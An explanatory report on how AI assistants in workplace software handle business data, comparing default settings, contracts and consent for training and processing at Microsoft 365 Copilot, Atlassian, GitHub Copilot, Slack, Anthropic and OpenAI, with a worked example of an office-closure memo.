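# Default settings and consent to AI use of business data

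## What happens to business data inside an AI service

Many of the programs that firms use for email, documents and project tracking now include an AI assistant that answers employees' questions, summarizes text and writes drafts. The assistant uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. A general model has no information about a particular firm's contracts or staff, so the software supplies it with the firm's files and messages. These contain prices, plans and trade secrets, along with personal details of employees, clients and other people who may not know the assistant exists.

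The vendor, the company that sells the software, can use business data in four ways. Answering means processing the text an employee submits in order to reply to it. Retrieval means searching stored files when somebody asks a question and giving the model the results, without changing the model. Retention means keeping questions and answers after the software has handled the request. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, using the data, which can then influence later answers to anyone who uses the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, often private, dataset.

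Many of these uses depend on a setting, and every setting has a default that applies until someone changes it. With an opt-out setting, the use happens unless someone refuses, and with an opt-in setting, it happens only if someone agrees.

### One memo in a workplace assistant

Suppose an operations manager at an engineering firm writes a memo about closing the Leeds office. The memo lists eleven people who will lose their jobs, mentions that one is on sick leave, and states what a client pays for maintenance. The firm uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells alongside Word, Outlook and its other office programs.

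The memo starts in the firm's tenant, its separate area in Microsoft's cloud. The manager saves it to a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, and the site's sharing rules determine who can open it. Employees who run a site usually control those rules, but administrators, who can change settings for the whole organisation, can tighten them. A data processing agreement is the contract that limits what a vendor may do with a customer's personal data. In the April 2025 edition of its agreement, Microsoft (2025) commits to processing customer data only to provide its products on the customer's "documented instructions" and for a short list of business operations that do not involve reading the content, such as billing and financial reporting.

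Next, the software makes the memo easier to find by building a semantic index, which converts text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for an office "closure" can then turn up a memo that mentions only "consolidating sites". Microsoft creates this index automatically for every Copilot customer, and customers cannot disable it. An administrator can keep a sensitive site out of the index, but the same setting also removes that site from ordinary search.

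Copilot searches only material that the person asking already has permission to open, as Microsoft explains in its description of the architecture, so indexing the memo does not make it available to everyone. When a colleague asks what is planned for Leeds, the search will miss the memo if the manager saved it in a private folder. If the manager saved it to a site that somebody opened to the whole firm two years ago for another purpose, the search can find it, even if the colleague did not know it existed. Security staff use the term "oversharing" when files are open to more people than need them.

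The colleague writes the question, and the software then picks the relevant passages and copies them into the prompt, the text that goes to the model. Some prompts also trigger a web search. Microsoft tells users of Copilot Chat that Bing receives a few words based on the prompt, with no link to the user's account or organisation, and that Bing handles data differently from the office programs. In an example from Microsoft's 2024 privacy documentation, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company named Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary. The software sends Bing two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", which include the company's name but not the possible acquisition.

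The prompt now reaches a model, which another company may run. Microsoft hosts some models itself, and data sent to those does not leave Microsoft. Other models belong to a subprocessor, a company that a vendor uses to process its customers' data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a subprocessor for Copilot. Microsoft's agreement with the customer still applies when a subprocessor handles the data, and Microsoft's contracts require subprocessors to use the data only for the service it hired them to provide. Other model companies act as independent processors. They handle data under their own terms, outside Microsoft's agreement, and only after an administrator has switched them on.

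A global administrator, the role with the widest powers in a tenant, controls the setting for Anthropic's models, which Microsoft has turned on by default in most regions and off in some. Neither the memo's author nor the colleague has a say, although Copilot shows on screen when a Claude model is in use. An administrator who does nothing can also end up with a new subprocessor. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) gave administrators until 24 July 2026 to act, after which the setting would turn on automatically.

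Customers of Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, give general authorisation for subprocessors by entering into its data processing agreement (Atlassian, 2026). Atlassian then gives thirty days' notice of each new subprocessor, but only to customers who have subscribed to the notices. The only remedy for a customer who objects is to end its order for the affected product.

After the colleague receives the answer, Microsoft keeps a copy of the question and answer in a hidden folder of the colleague's mailbox, which compliance staff can search with tools made for legal investigations. Administrators set how long the copies last. Deleting the chat only removes it from the colleague's screen. If the firm's policy is to keep chats for 30 days and the colleague deletes one on day 10, investigators can still find it until the 30 days are up and for several days after that. Even when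 the policy is to delete chats after one day, deletion can take about 16 days, and a legal hold suspends deletion until the hold ends.

Different retention periods apply when a firm builds its own assistant on OpenAI's programming interface. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Only customers whom OpenAI approves can have their content excluded from these logs. One way is zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to keep prompts and answers after processing, subject to stated exceptions. Further storage depends on which function the firm's programmers call. Text sent through the basic chat function normally leaves no other stored copy, while a file uploaded for searching stays until somebody deletes it. The programmer who chooses the function therefore determines how long the firm's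 data is kept, and may not think of this as a privacy decision.

Training is the last possible step. Microsoft does not use Copilot's prompts, answers or retrieved files to train foundation models, the general-purpose models on which such products run. That commitment covers this memo, so the firm has nothing to switch off. If the manager had instead entered the closure plan as a task in Jira, Atlassian's software would have sorted it into metadata, such as an effort estimate, and in-app data, meaning the words of the task. In a worked example, Atlassian, by contrast with Microsoft, describes removing details that identify people directly, such as names and email addresses (de-identification), and then analysing material from many customers for patterns that can improve its products for all of them. That description covers more than model training and does not specify when a model's weights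 change. De-identification also has limits. The phrase "the Leeds welder on sick leave" contains no name, but colleagues in Leeds would know who it was.

Atlassian began using customer data this way on 17 August 2026, according to its *Data contribution FAQs*. The default for in-app data depends on the customer's subscription plan, and an administrator can change it. *Data contribution settings*, also from Atlassian, explains that some plans have no setting for metadata. Customers on those plans cannot control the use of their metadata.

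### Reach and reversibility

The four uses differ in who could come to learn what the memo contains and in what it takes to undo them.

| Use | Who could learn the memo's contents | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The person who asked; the company running the model handles the text during the request | The model itself keeps nothing, but the reader cannot unread the answer |
| Retrieval | Anyone with permission to open the memo who asks a related question | Changing the permissions, excluding the site or deleting the file stops later searches |
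| Retention | Administrators and investigators with search tools; in some services, the vendor's reviewers | Deleting the copies, unless a legal hold or the vendor's own rules keep them |
| Training | Potentially anyone who uses the trained model, including people at other firms | Retraining the model without the memo, or withdrawing the model |

Undoing one use of business data may leave others in place. If the manager notices the mistake and deletes the memo, Copilot will stop retrieving it, but the colleague's saved chat will still quote it, and an administrator has to delete that copy separately. If a vendor had trained a model on the memo, neither deletion would change the model's weights.

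A model trained on a document may learn only general patterns from it. The danger comes from memorization, in which the model stores specific training text in its weights, followed by extraction, in which someone gets that text back out through the model's answers. The risk also depends on who can use the model. A model that a firm fine-tunes for its own legal department can expose a memorized memo only to that department, whereas a model that serves all of a vendor's customers can expose it to any of them.

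### Consent and authorisation

Software documentation uses the word "consent" for an administrative act. Microsoft's guide to signing in to applications defines consent as a user authorising an application to access protected resources on that user's behalf. Administrators can also authorise access to the whole organisation's data. Microsoft's *Grant tenant-wide admin consent to applications* warns that a single such grant gives the application and its publisher access to the organisation's data.

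Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent more narrowly in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person expresses through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data is about, which in the memo includes the employee on sick leave.

An administrator who enables an outside model company authorises a use of data on behalf of the firm, and with it on behalf of the staff, clients and other people mentioned in the firm's files. This does not amount to an employee's consent, because consent has to come from the person affected, who must know what is proposed and be free to refuse. The authorisation can still be proper without consent, since European law also lets organisations process personal data on other grounds.

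In law, the firm is the controller, which determines why and how the data is processed, and the vendor is normally a processor acting for it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2020) summary of draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, only a controller may decide whose data to process, which data, for how long, and who has access. Vendors' contracts follow the same division. If the employee on sick leave wrote to Microsoft about the memo, Microsoft would send the request back to the firm. Atlassian's customer terms of December 2023 made the customer responsible for obtaining all required consents from end users, the people with accounts. Its 2026 agreement also covers personal data about any other individuals whose details a customer uploads, such as the client in the memo, who has no account.

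Both companies also count a customer's product configuration among the customer's documented instructions. Neither agreement distinguishes settings an administrator chose from settings nobody opened, so on a plain reading, an untouched default is an instruction from the customer.

### The claim about defaults and its rivals

According to the claim about defaults, whether business data is used depends more on the default setting than on any deliberate choice. A count of untouched settings cannot establish this, because it includes both administrators who read the terms, approved of them and left the setting on, and administrators who never visited the page. Only the first group would have turned the setting on if it had started as off.

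A proper test therefore needs two similar groups of customers with opposite defaults. Let *p*(on) be the share of customers who have the use switched on when the default is on, and *p*(off) the share who have it switched on when the default is off. Customers who want the use regardless make up *p*(off). Customers who refuse it regardless make up 1 − *p*(on). Everyone else takes whatever the default happens to be, and their share is

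*p*(on) − *p*(off),

provided that nobody moves away from a default merely because it is the default. The claim holds for a given use if this share is above one half. With invented figures of 90% and 15%, the default accounts for 75% of customers and the claim is right. With 60% and 45% it accounts for 15%, and the claim is wrong. The groups do have to be alike. If a vendor switches a feature off only in countries with strict privacy laws, a low figure there may reflect cautious customers as much as the default. A share of customers is also not a share of data, since a few large firms that choose carefully could hold most of it.

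The second part of the claim, that the people whose data is involved are rarely asked, needs separate evidence. An administrator could fully understand the Leeds question and still turn the feature on without telling the eleven employees.

In three other accounts, something other than the default setting determines how business data is used. In the first, it is the signed contract, and settings operate only within the contract's limits. If so, two customers with the same default but different agreements should see different outcomes, and changing the default should not permit a use that the agreement forbids. This account must also allow for contracts that change. Microsoft fixes its data protection terms for the length of a subscription, but it can attach new terms to new features, and the customer may decline to use those features.

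Another explanation, which applies mainly to retrieval inside a firm, is that file permissions determine how exposed business data is. If so, the memo's exposure should change when someone edits the sharing settings on the Leeds site, and barely change when a vendor switches an AI feature on or off. Permissions also have defaults, so a test has to separate sites that someone chose to open from sites that were open by default.

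The remaining competing explanation is system design, meaning what the software can do regardless of contracts or settings. For example, a vendor may build an index that customers cannot turn off, or a file store that keeps files until someone deletes them. If this explanation is right, outcomes should be much the same for customers with different contracts and settings, and should change when the vendor rebuilds the product.

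## What settings and contracts say about training on business data

Public contracts limit how a vendor may use customer data for training, and help pages list the training settings and their defaults. Both are good evidence of what vendors promise and preset, but not of what they do with the data. A customer who turns a training setting off can see that it is off, but cannot check whether the vendor left that customer's files out of the next training run. Vendors also rarely publish how many customers keep the default settings.

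The documents can still show who has a choice about training and what the default is. Most of the detail below comes from Atlassian and GitHub, because both changed their rules in 2026 and explained the changes at length.

### Atlassian's change of 17 August 2026

Before August 2026, Atlassian used the contents of a customer's Jira and Confluence (its program for shared documents) to improve the service for that customer alone, for instance by spotting similar documents to improve search results. On 17 August it began using this data to improve its products for all customers, a practice it calls data contribution. Atlassian has roughly 300,000 customer organisations, according to Carey's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (2026).

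Administrators had months to prepare. According to Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*, the new settings began to appear in administrators' control panels on 16 April and reached every eligible customer by 19 May, 90 days before the change took effect. Ordinary users seem to have heard about it second-hand. One customer on the user forum Atlassian Community (2026) advised another to ask their administrators for a copy of an email that Atlassian had apparently sent administrators the week before.

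In-app data is the words that people write, from Confluence pages and comments on Jira tasks to the names of custom emoji. Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* divides metadata into content attributes and common patterns. Content attributes are measurements and labels that the software derives from content, such as a page's readability score, the end date of a stretch of project work, or the classification "sales work item". Atlassian states that the attributes it uses across customers reveal no health, location, workforce or financial information. Common patterns are words and phrases that Atlassian extracts from search queries and results, conversations with its chat assistant Rovo, and items that customers configure. It keeps phrases that recur across many customers, such as "vacation policy", and drops rare ones that may be unique to a single organisation.

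The term "metadata" therefore covers some of what employees type. If the operations manager from the earlier example asked Rovo about closing the Leeds office, the firm would rely on the frequency filter to discard the question, because most plans have no setting to exclude it. The filter probably would discard it, since few other customers are closing an office in Leeds. Atlassian does not specify how many customers must use a phrase before it counts as common.

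The table shows the starting point on each plan.

| Highest plan in the organisation | Metadata | Can an administrator refuse metadata use? | In-app data | Can an administrator change the in-app setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Used | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | Used | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | Used | No | Off | Yes |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes |

Atlassian's version of this table lists metadata as "On" for all four plans, but that is a default, which customers can change, only on Enterprise. On the other three plans, the use of metadata is a condition of the service. A customer who objects can buy Enterprise, qualify for an exemption or stop using the products.

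#### Who can change the settings

Atlassian uses "organisation" to mean a group of products under one administration. Only an organisation's administrators can see and change its contribution settings, and a firm with several organisations has to set each one separately. Administrators can include or exclude individual products, individual Confluence spaces, and some of the connectors that bring in material from other companies' software.

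Administrators can easily overlook two of the rules. Turning AI features on or off does not affect contribution, so removing Rovo from employees' screens does not stop Atlassian from using the firm's data. Also, Atlassian waits 30 days before using data in a newly added product, but a new space in a product the firm already has starts contributing at once. For example, a firm on the Standard plan might leave in-app data on and exclude its personnel space. If a manager later creates a space to plan the Leeds closure, that space contributes from its first day unless an administrator excludes it too.

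Data contribution is off for some Atlassian customers, and their administrators cannot turn it on. *Data contribution settings availability* lists organisations that control their own encryption keys, those on Atlassian's government or isolated cloud services, those that comply with HIPAA (the US law on health information), and certain government and financial customers. Atlassian excludes every organisation associated with a government entity, except educational institutions, so a state university gets the default settings for its plan.

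Atlassian also does not use data from products that have no contribution setting yet, such as the video tool Loom and the code hosting service Bitbucket. It plans to add settings for more products, with notice, so the range of data it uses is likely to grow.

#### A firm with two plans

Suppose the engineering firm pays for Jira Standard and Confluence Premium. Atlassian applies the defaults of the organisation's highest active plan, here Premium, to both products. It uses the firm's metadata but not its in-app data, such as the text of Jira tasks, unless an administrator turns on in-app contribution. If the firm had bought Confluence Standard instead, in-app contribution would have been on by default for those tasks.

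Atlassian counts trials as active plans. A firm with Confluence Standard that tries out Jira Premium has the Premium defaults during the trial. If its highest plan changes when the trial ends, the firm gets 30 days to review its settings before Atlassian acts on the new ones.

Suppose the firm moves up to Enterprise and its administrator turns off metadata contribution. A year later, the firm goes back to Premium to save money. Atlassian keeps a customer's selections through a downgrade wherever it can, so the in-app setting stays as it was. But Premium has no metadata setting, so Atlassian turns metadata contribution on. It notifies the firm and allows 30 days to review the new settings before it starts to use the data. The administrator can't change the metadata setting during those 30 days, and the refusal stays in force only if the firm returns to Enterprise or qualifies for an exemption.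 The refusal lapses because of a billing decision, which neither the default nor the administrator's attention can explain.

Under Atlassian's downgrade rule, a firm that drops from Premium to Standard keeps in-app contribution off, whereas a firm that bought Standard in the first place starts with it on. Both groups have the same plan and terms, so comparing how many firms in each now have contribution on would give a rough measure of how much the default affects firms' settings. The comparison is imperfect because firms that once paid for Premium are probably larger and may have more staff to manage such settings.

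#### Withdrawing data

If a customer opts out after contributing, Atlassian promises to remove the customer's in-app data from its improvement datasets within 30 days and metadata within 90 days. It also promises to retrain any models trained on that data. This is a substantial commitment because training is hard to undo, but Atlassian sets no date for the retraining, and customers cannot see whether it has happened.

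The promise is also narrower than the FAQ suggests. Atlassian's support documentation applies the 90-day limit only to content attributes. The company may keep common patterns and other recurring data for up to seven years once it has aggregated them so that they no longer link to individual customers. Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* adds that the company cannot apply a customer's choice of storage region to this aggregated data. An administrator who opts out in month six therefore removes the firm's pages from the datasets, but not the phrases that Atlassian has drawn from the firm's employees' searches. How much that matters depends on the filter and on whether text without names can be recovered from a trained model, which only experiments can settle.

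#### Since August

A later version of Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* confirms that the change took effect on 17 August, as scheduled. It lists the same defaults, and Enterprise is still the only plan on which a customer can refuse metadata use.

Atlassian revised its customer agreement again in September 2026, introducing products with usage-based charges, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. In the new version, in force from 1 October, the purposes for which Atlassian may use customer data are listed in a schedule to the data processing agreement rather than in the agreement itself (Atlassian, 2026). Customers accept these terms by clicking a button or by using the products.

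The customer is still responsible for obtaining consents. A firm on the Premium plan must therefore get any consent that the use of metadata requires, from people such as the employee on sick leave, but it cannot stop the use if one of them refuses.

### GitHub Copilot and personal accounts

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts code for many programmers. Its assistant, GitHub Copilot, suggests code as programmers type and answers questions about code. It is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train models on data from users of three individual plans, Free, Pro and Pro+, unless they opted out. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

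GitHub trains on what it calls interaction data, which covers what users type, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, and the structure of the project. It does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code that is only being stored. But if a programmer opens a private file and asks Copilot to fix an error in it, the passages that Copilot reads become interaction data, and GitHub can train on them.

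GitHub changed its contract along with the setting. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who do not opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to use their inputs and outputs to develop and train AI models. GitHub will not pass the data to outside model companies for their own training. Opting out stops the collection "from that point forward". Unlike Atlassian, GitHub does not promise to retrain models already trained on the data, although users can ask it to delete their personal data.

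The scheme excludes customers on the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub states that its data protection agreement still governs accounts provided by an organisation and that it will not use their data for AI training. These customers have no opt-out setting to overlook. The exclusion is the clearest evidence so far for the view that contracts decide whether business data is used for training. Two programmers can use the same software on similar code, and GitHub may train on one's work but not the other's because different agreements cover their accounts.

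#### Where the business contract does not reach

The protection depends on GitHub recognising that the work belongs to a business. GitHub excludes data from repositories (project folders) that an enterprise owns, whichever plan the programmer has. In the discussion that followed the announcement, it said it also excludes the data of anyone whose account is a member of a paid organisation or an outside collaborator with one. A programmer who uses a personal account to work on an employer's GitHub repository is therefore often covered.

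Suppose instead that the engineering firm keeps its code on its own server, and one of its programmers has a personal Pro subscription for weekend projects. The programmer opens the firm's pricing software and asks Copilot to speed up a slow calculation. The account has no link to the firm, and neither has a repository on GitHub, but GitHub acknowledged in the same discussion that Copilot can work without a connection to any repository. The only agreement that applies is between GitHub and the programmer, who has granted a licence over code that belongs to the employer. The firm's administrator has no setting to change because the account does not belong to the firm.

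When an employer supplies the account, GitHub treats the employer as the controller for most personal data, and the employer can adjust the account's privacy settings. When an employee supplies it, the employer has to rely on workplace rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, approves Copilot for university code only under licences the university manages, and it bars personal plans unless the user has disabled AI training and obtained written permission in advance. The policy works only if staff read and follow it.

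heise's *Only with opt-out* reported complaints that users can opt out only for their whole account, not for single repositories. A programmer who is happy to share hobby code but must protect an employer's code has to make the same choice for both.

GitHub warned in March that the list of affected products might grow. By late 2026, the list also included Max, another individual plan, according to the review site Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*. In August, GitHub (2026) announced a single Copilot for its website and mobile app, on by default from 28 September at the earliest. GitHub keeps this Copilot's chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. An administrator can opt out, but the organisation's staff then lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

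### Earlier changes at OpenAI, Slack and Anthropic

These arrangements follow a pattern that vendors set over the previous three years, in which business contracts and personal accounts drifted apart.

OpenAI made the first prominent change, which favoured customers. Until 1 March 2023, it could use data that firms sent through its programming interface to improve its models unless they opted out. From that date, it would do so only if they opted in. The change coincided with the launch of the interface's ChatGPT models, which OpenAI wanted firms to build into their own products. Personal accounts on the ChatGPT website stayed under an opt-out, so the default for a firm's data depended on whether a programmer sent it through the interface or a colleague pasted it into a personal account. OpenAI still had both rules in 2025.

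In May 2024, users of Slack, the workplace messaging service, noticed a passage in its privacy principles about training on customer data. Slack analysed customers' messages and files to develop models that worked across all its customers, such as those that suggest channels and emoji or rank search results. To opt out, a workspace owner had to email Slack with a particular subject line. Ordinary members could not opt out, even for their own messages. Slack replied that it did not train generative models, the kind that write text, on customer data. It reworded the principles but kept the opt-out by email. Slack's customers were businesses with signed agreements, and many of them paid, but Slack still used their data by default.

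In August 2025, Anthropic wrote a split between consumer and commercial customers into its terms. It asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It would keep the data of those who agreed for five years, and of those who did not for 30 days. The change did not affect customers under its commercial terms, including firms that use its programming interface. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using the service. The notice required a response, as an opt-in would, but its training switch was already on, so anyone who pressed accept without changing it had agreed. The arrangement was still current in March 2026, when GitHub cited similar terms at Anthropic, Microsoft and the software company JetBrains in support of its own change.

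### What a review of privacy policies found

Individual cases draw attention because people complained about them, so they may not be typical. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, compares six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The researchers collected the privacy policy covering each company's chatbot, along with related documents, and coded them by hand against the same questions, drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

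All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. The policies often left out essential information, and the researchers had no access to the training itself, so they could report only what the policies allowed or implied.

The study supports the claim about defaults for personal accounts, where an opt-out was the norm. However, it covers only consumer chatbots from six companies in one country, so it does not estimate how many office software vendors train on their business customers' data. It matters to firms because of the gap that GitHub's case shows. An employee who pastes the Leeds memo into a personal chatbot account moves it from a contract that may forbid training to one that probably allows it.

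### Why vendors choose opt-out

Atlassian justifies its change by arguing that learning from richer and more diverse data will improve its AI features for everyone. Its examples are modest. Rovo might offer to create a task where it now asks whether the user needs help, or might work out from context whether "ML" means machine learning or, in a factory, maximum load.

Over the previous year, GitHub had trained on interaction data from Microsoft's own employees. It reported "meaningful improvements", including programmers accepting more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, but gave no figures. It argues that data from outside the company would extend those gains to a wider range of work. The result shows that useful data can come from employees of the company running the project.

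These reasons explain why a company would want the data, but not why silence should count as agreement. GitHub's remaining reason, that its approach matches established industry practice, would justify any default that enough companies adopt. A better argument for using data by default is that an improved model benefits all customers, whether or not they contribute, and one customer's data makes almost no difference to the result. Even customers who would be glad for everyone to contribute therefore have little reason to look for the setting. Under an opt-in, the vendor would get data from only a small and unusual group of customers.

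This argument works only if most customers leave settings alone. If they do, the vendor cannot treat their inaction under an opt-out as approval, since the same inaction under an opt-in would have been a refusal. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Atlassian's table. If diverse data were the overriding concern, the complex projects of Premium and Enterprise customers would be among the most valuable material, yet Atlassian leaves out those customers' text unless they volunteer it.

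Vendors can reply that refusing puts little burden on users. GitHub tells users who opt out of training that they will keep all of Copilot's features, and both companies gave at least a month's notice. Some users objected for other reasons. heise quoted one who wanted a discount in return for improving models that GitHub sells.

### Whether protection follows price

Critics of these schemes often conclude that privacy has become a premium feature, and Atlassian's plans partly support them. Standard is a paid plan but has the same defaults as Free. The in-app default is off on Premium, and only Enterprise customers can refuse metadata use. Payment is not the only factor, though, because government bodies are excluded whatever their plan.

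GitHub gives people who pay for Pro or Pro+ the same training default as people on the Free plan, though heise reports that students and teachers who get Pro for free are exempt. Business customers have contractual protection and may pay less than individual subscribers. In 2025 GitHub charged $19 a month per person for Business and $39 a month for Pro+. Similarly, Anthropic's consumer rules cover Max, its most expensive individual plan.

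| Product and plan | Does the customer pay? | Starting point for training | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian Free | No | In-app data on | The organisation's administrators |
| Atlassian Standard | Yes | In-app data on | The organisation's administrators |
| Atlassian Premium and Enterprise | Yes | In-app data off | The organisation's administrators |
| GitHub Copilot Free | No | On | The account holder |
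| GitHub Copilot Pro and Pro+ | Yes | On | The account holder |
| GitHub Copilot Pro for students and teachers | No | Exempt | No choice needed |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | Yes | No training, by contract | No choice needed |
| Slack, 2024 (models across customers) | Some do | On | The workspace owner, by email |
| Anthropic Free, Pro and Max, 2025 | Some do | Switch already on in a notice that users had to answer | The account holder |
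| OpenAI programming interface, from March 2023 | Yes | Off | The customer |

The kind of agreement predicts whether training is on by default better than the price does. When a firm signs as an organisation, the vendor usually either rules out training on the firm's text or leaves it off by default, with Slack and Atlassian's cheaper plans as the main exceptions. When a person signs up alone, training is usually on by default. This may be because firms have lawyers and can take a large contract elsewhere, and because a vendor that trained on trade secrets would risk losing the customers who bring in most of its revenue. The same pressure may explain Atlassian's plans, since the firms that buy Premium and Enterprise are more likely to have someone who reads the terms. Part of the apparent price of privacy may therefore reflect the bargaining power of larger customers.

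The role of default settings in AI training on business data varies by vendor. At GitHub, the contract determines whether business accounts' data is used for training, and a default setting applies only where there is no business contract. Atlassian's contract permits training, and a setting determines whether the text of pages and tasks is used.

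## Microsoft 365 Copilot: one feature, different defaults by region

Atlassian and GitHub vary their defaults between subscription plans, so the customers with each default differ in size and spending. Microsoft 365 Copilot allows a closer comparison because Microsoft sells the same assistant in most of the world under largely the same contract, but has varied the defaults for one group of settings by region and over time. These settings control whether Copilot may send an employee's question, and the passages it retrieves to answer it, to a model that another company runs.

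### From opt-in to on by default

Microsoft first offered Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot in September 2025. The models were off by default, and firms whose administrators opted in accepted Anthropic's commercial terms. According to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, Microsoft said at the time that its customer agreements, data location promises and copyright protection did not apply to this use.

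On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a change Microsoft had announced to administrators on 8 December 2025. This brought Claude under Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft turned Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers. It left them off by default in the UK, the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Customers on its US government cloud got no setting because the models lacked the security certification that federal agencies require.

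European administrators who had already opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again, because Microsoft turned the new setting off by default. Elsewhere, Claude was now on even at firms that had ignored the September offer. The new terms gave customers in both places more protection, but only the European administrators had to agree to them.

Copilot had always run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own servers. In July, Microsoft also added an option for OpenAI to run them on its own infrastructure under Microsoft's supervision, according to *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026). The setting appeared on 9 July, switched off, and turned on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator had selected "No users". Microsoft listed the rollout as worldwide for eligible customers. These seem to have included European tenants, since the Dutch Microsoft partner Wortell warned its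 clients about the date in *OpenAI becomes a subprocessor in Microsoft 365*. Jain also found a second notice, under which the models stay off until an administrator opts in. Jain thinks Microsoft sent the two notices to different kinds of customer, but gives no source for who received which.

The table shows the default for a tenant whose administrator never opened the settings page.

| Date | Change | Most commercial tenants | EU and EFTA | UK |
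|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude under Anthropic's terms | Off | Off | Off |
| 7 January 2026 | Claude under Microsoft's terms | On | Off | Off |
| 4 May 2026 | Claude in Excel and PowerPoint only | Already on | On | On |
| 24 July 2026 | Models that OpenAI runs | On, for tenants with the automatic notice | Same | Same |
| 9 December 2026 | Claude across Copilot | Already on | On | On |

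### What a new subprocessor changes

When Claude answers the colleague's question about the Leeds office, the passages from the memo leave Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Berry, 2026, *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*). Anthropic processes them in the United States, according to Office365ITPros. OpenAI's models are still Copilot's usual choice, so turning the setting on does not send everything to Anthropic. In some features, such as the Researcher agent, Claude handles a request only if the user selects it, but in Excel and PowerPoint the May setting allows Copilot to use Claude by default.

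The location matters to European customers because of the EU Data Boundary. This is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process commercial and public sector customers' data within the EU and EFTA, with published exceptions. In February 2025, Microsoft announced that the boundary was complete. In January 2026, it added Anthropic's models to the list of exceptions. The exception covers processing, and Microsoft promises in its notice about the May setting that it stores no customer data outside the boundary.

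Microsoft's agreement still covers processing by the models OpenAI runs, but some assurances do not carry over. Jain lists several certifications these models lack, including those for handling payment cards and health information. Microsoft also does not promise to keep this processing within a particular country.

A new subprocessor isn't allowed to train on the data. Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, confirms in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft's commitment not to train foundation models on this data also covers Claude. These settings therefore control who handles business data while answering a question, a smaller matter than the training that Atlassian's settings govern.

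### The May setting in European tenants

In spring 2026, Microsoft gave European and UK tenants a second, narrower Claude setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Sources disagree about whether it had any effect while the main Claude setting was off. The licensing adviser schneider.im told clients that Copilot would not use Claude anywhere until an administrator turned on the main setting. The Spanish IT firm Everywan, in *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, left the question open but leaned towards the same reading because of a warning in Microsoft's documentation that customers cannot use Claude unless they have enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor.

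The IT firm itelio republished Microsoft's notice to European customers as *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. The notice announced that a new setting was on for tenants whose main setting was off. Claude would be available to them in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May unless an administrator changed the new setting. Word would follow in the summer.

The way the two settings interact supports this. Microsoft describes them as separate and says that turning on the main setting locks the narrower one. If the narrower setting worked only while the main one was on, administrators could never change it while it had any effect. The line Everywan quotes comes from a warning that the old arrangement, under Anthropic's own terms, had ended on 1 May. It makes most sense as advice to firms still relying on that arrangement.

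Another notice seems to contradict this, but it concerns a different switch, since it directs administrators to the main setting. In that notice, dated 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that users could choose Claude when editing Word documents and that the option would be off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

A European tenant that received the May notice and did nothing therefore had Claude turned on in Excel and PowerPoint and turned off in the rest of Copilot. This may not be true of every older tenant. Microsoft explicitly states the default only for tenants created after 25 March 2026, and tells administrators of older ones to check the notices they received.

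### The switch on 9 December

On 5 November 2026, Lamanna announced that Microsoft would bring Claude inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. The post described the setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA and invited administrators to turn it on. Within ten days, administrators learned that Microsoft would turn it on itself. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that on 9 December Microsoft will enable Claude for all users in EU and EFTA tenants that have made no selection, but leave it off where an administrator has explicitly disabled it. Administrators can still turn it off later.

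Microsoft is also retiring the option that limits Claude to the office programs. Tenants with that option will move to "All users" unless they choose something else first, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). This affects firms that never changed the May default, but it also overrides the choice of any administrator who deliberately picked the narrower option as a compromise.

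In *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, Constantin (2026) reports, citing The Register, that Microsoft will enable Claude for UK tenants on the same date, although the UK lies outside the boundary and Anthropic will process the data in the United States.

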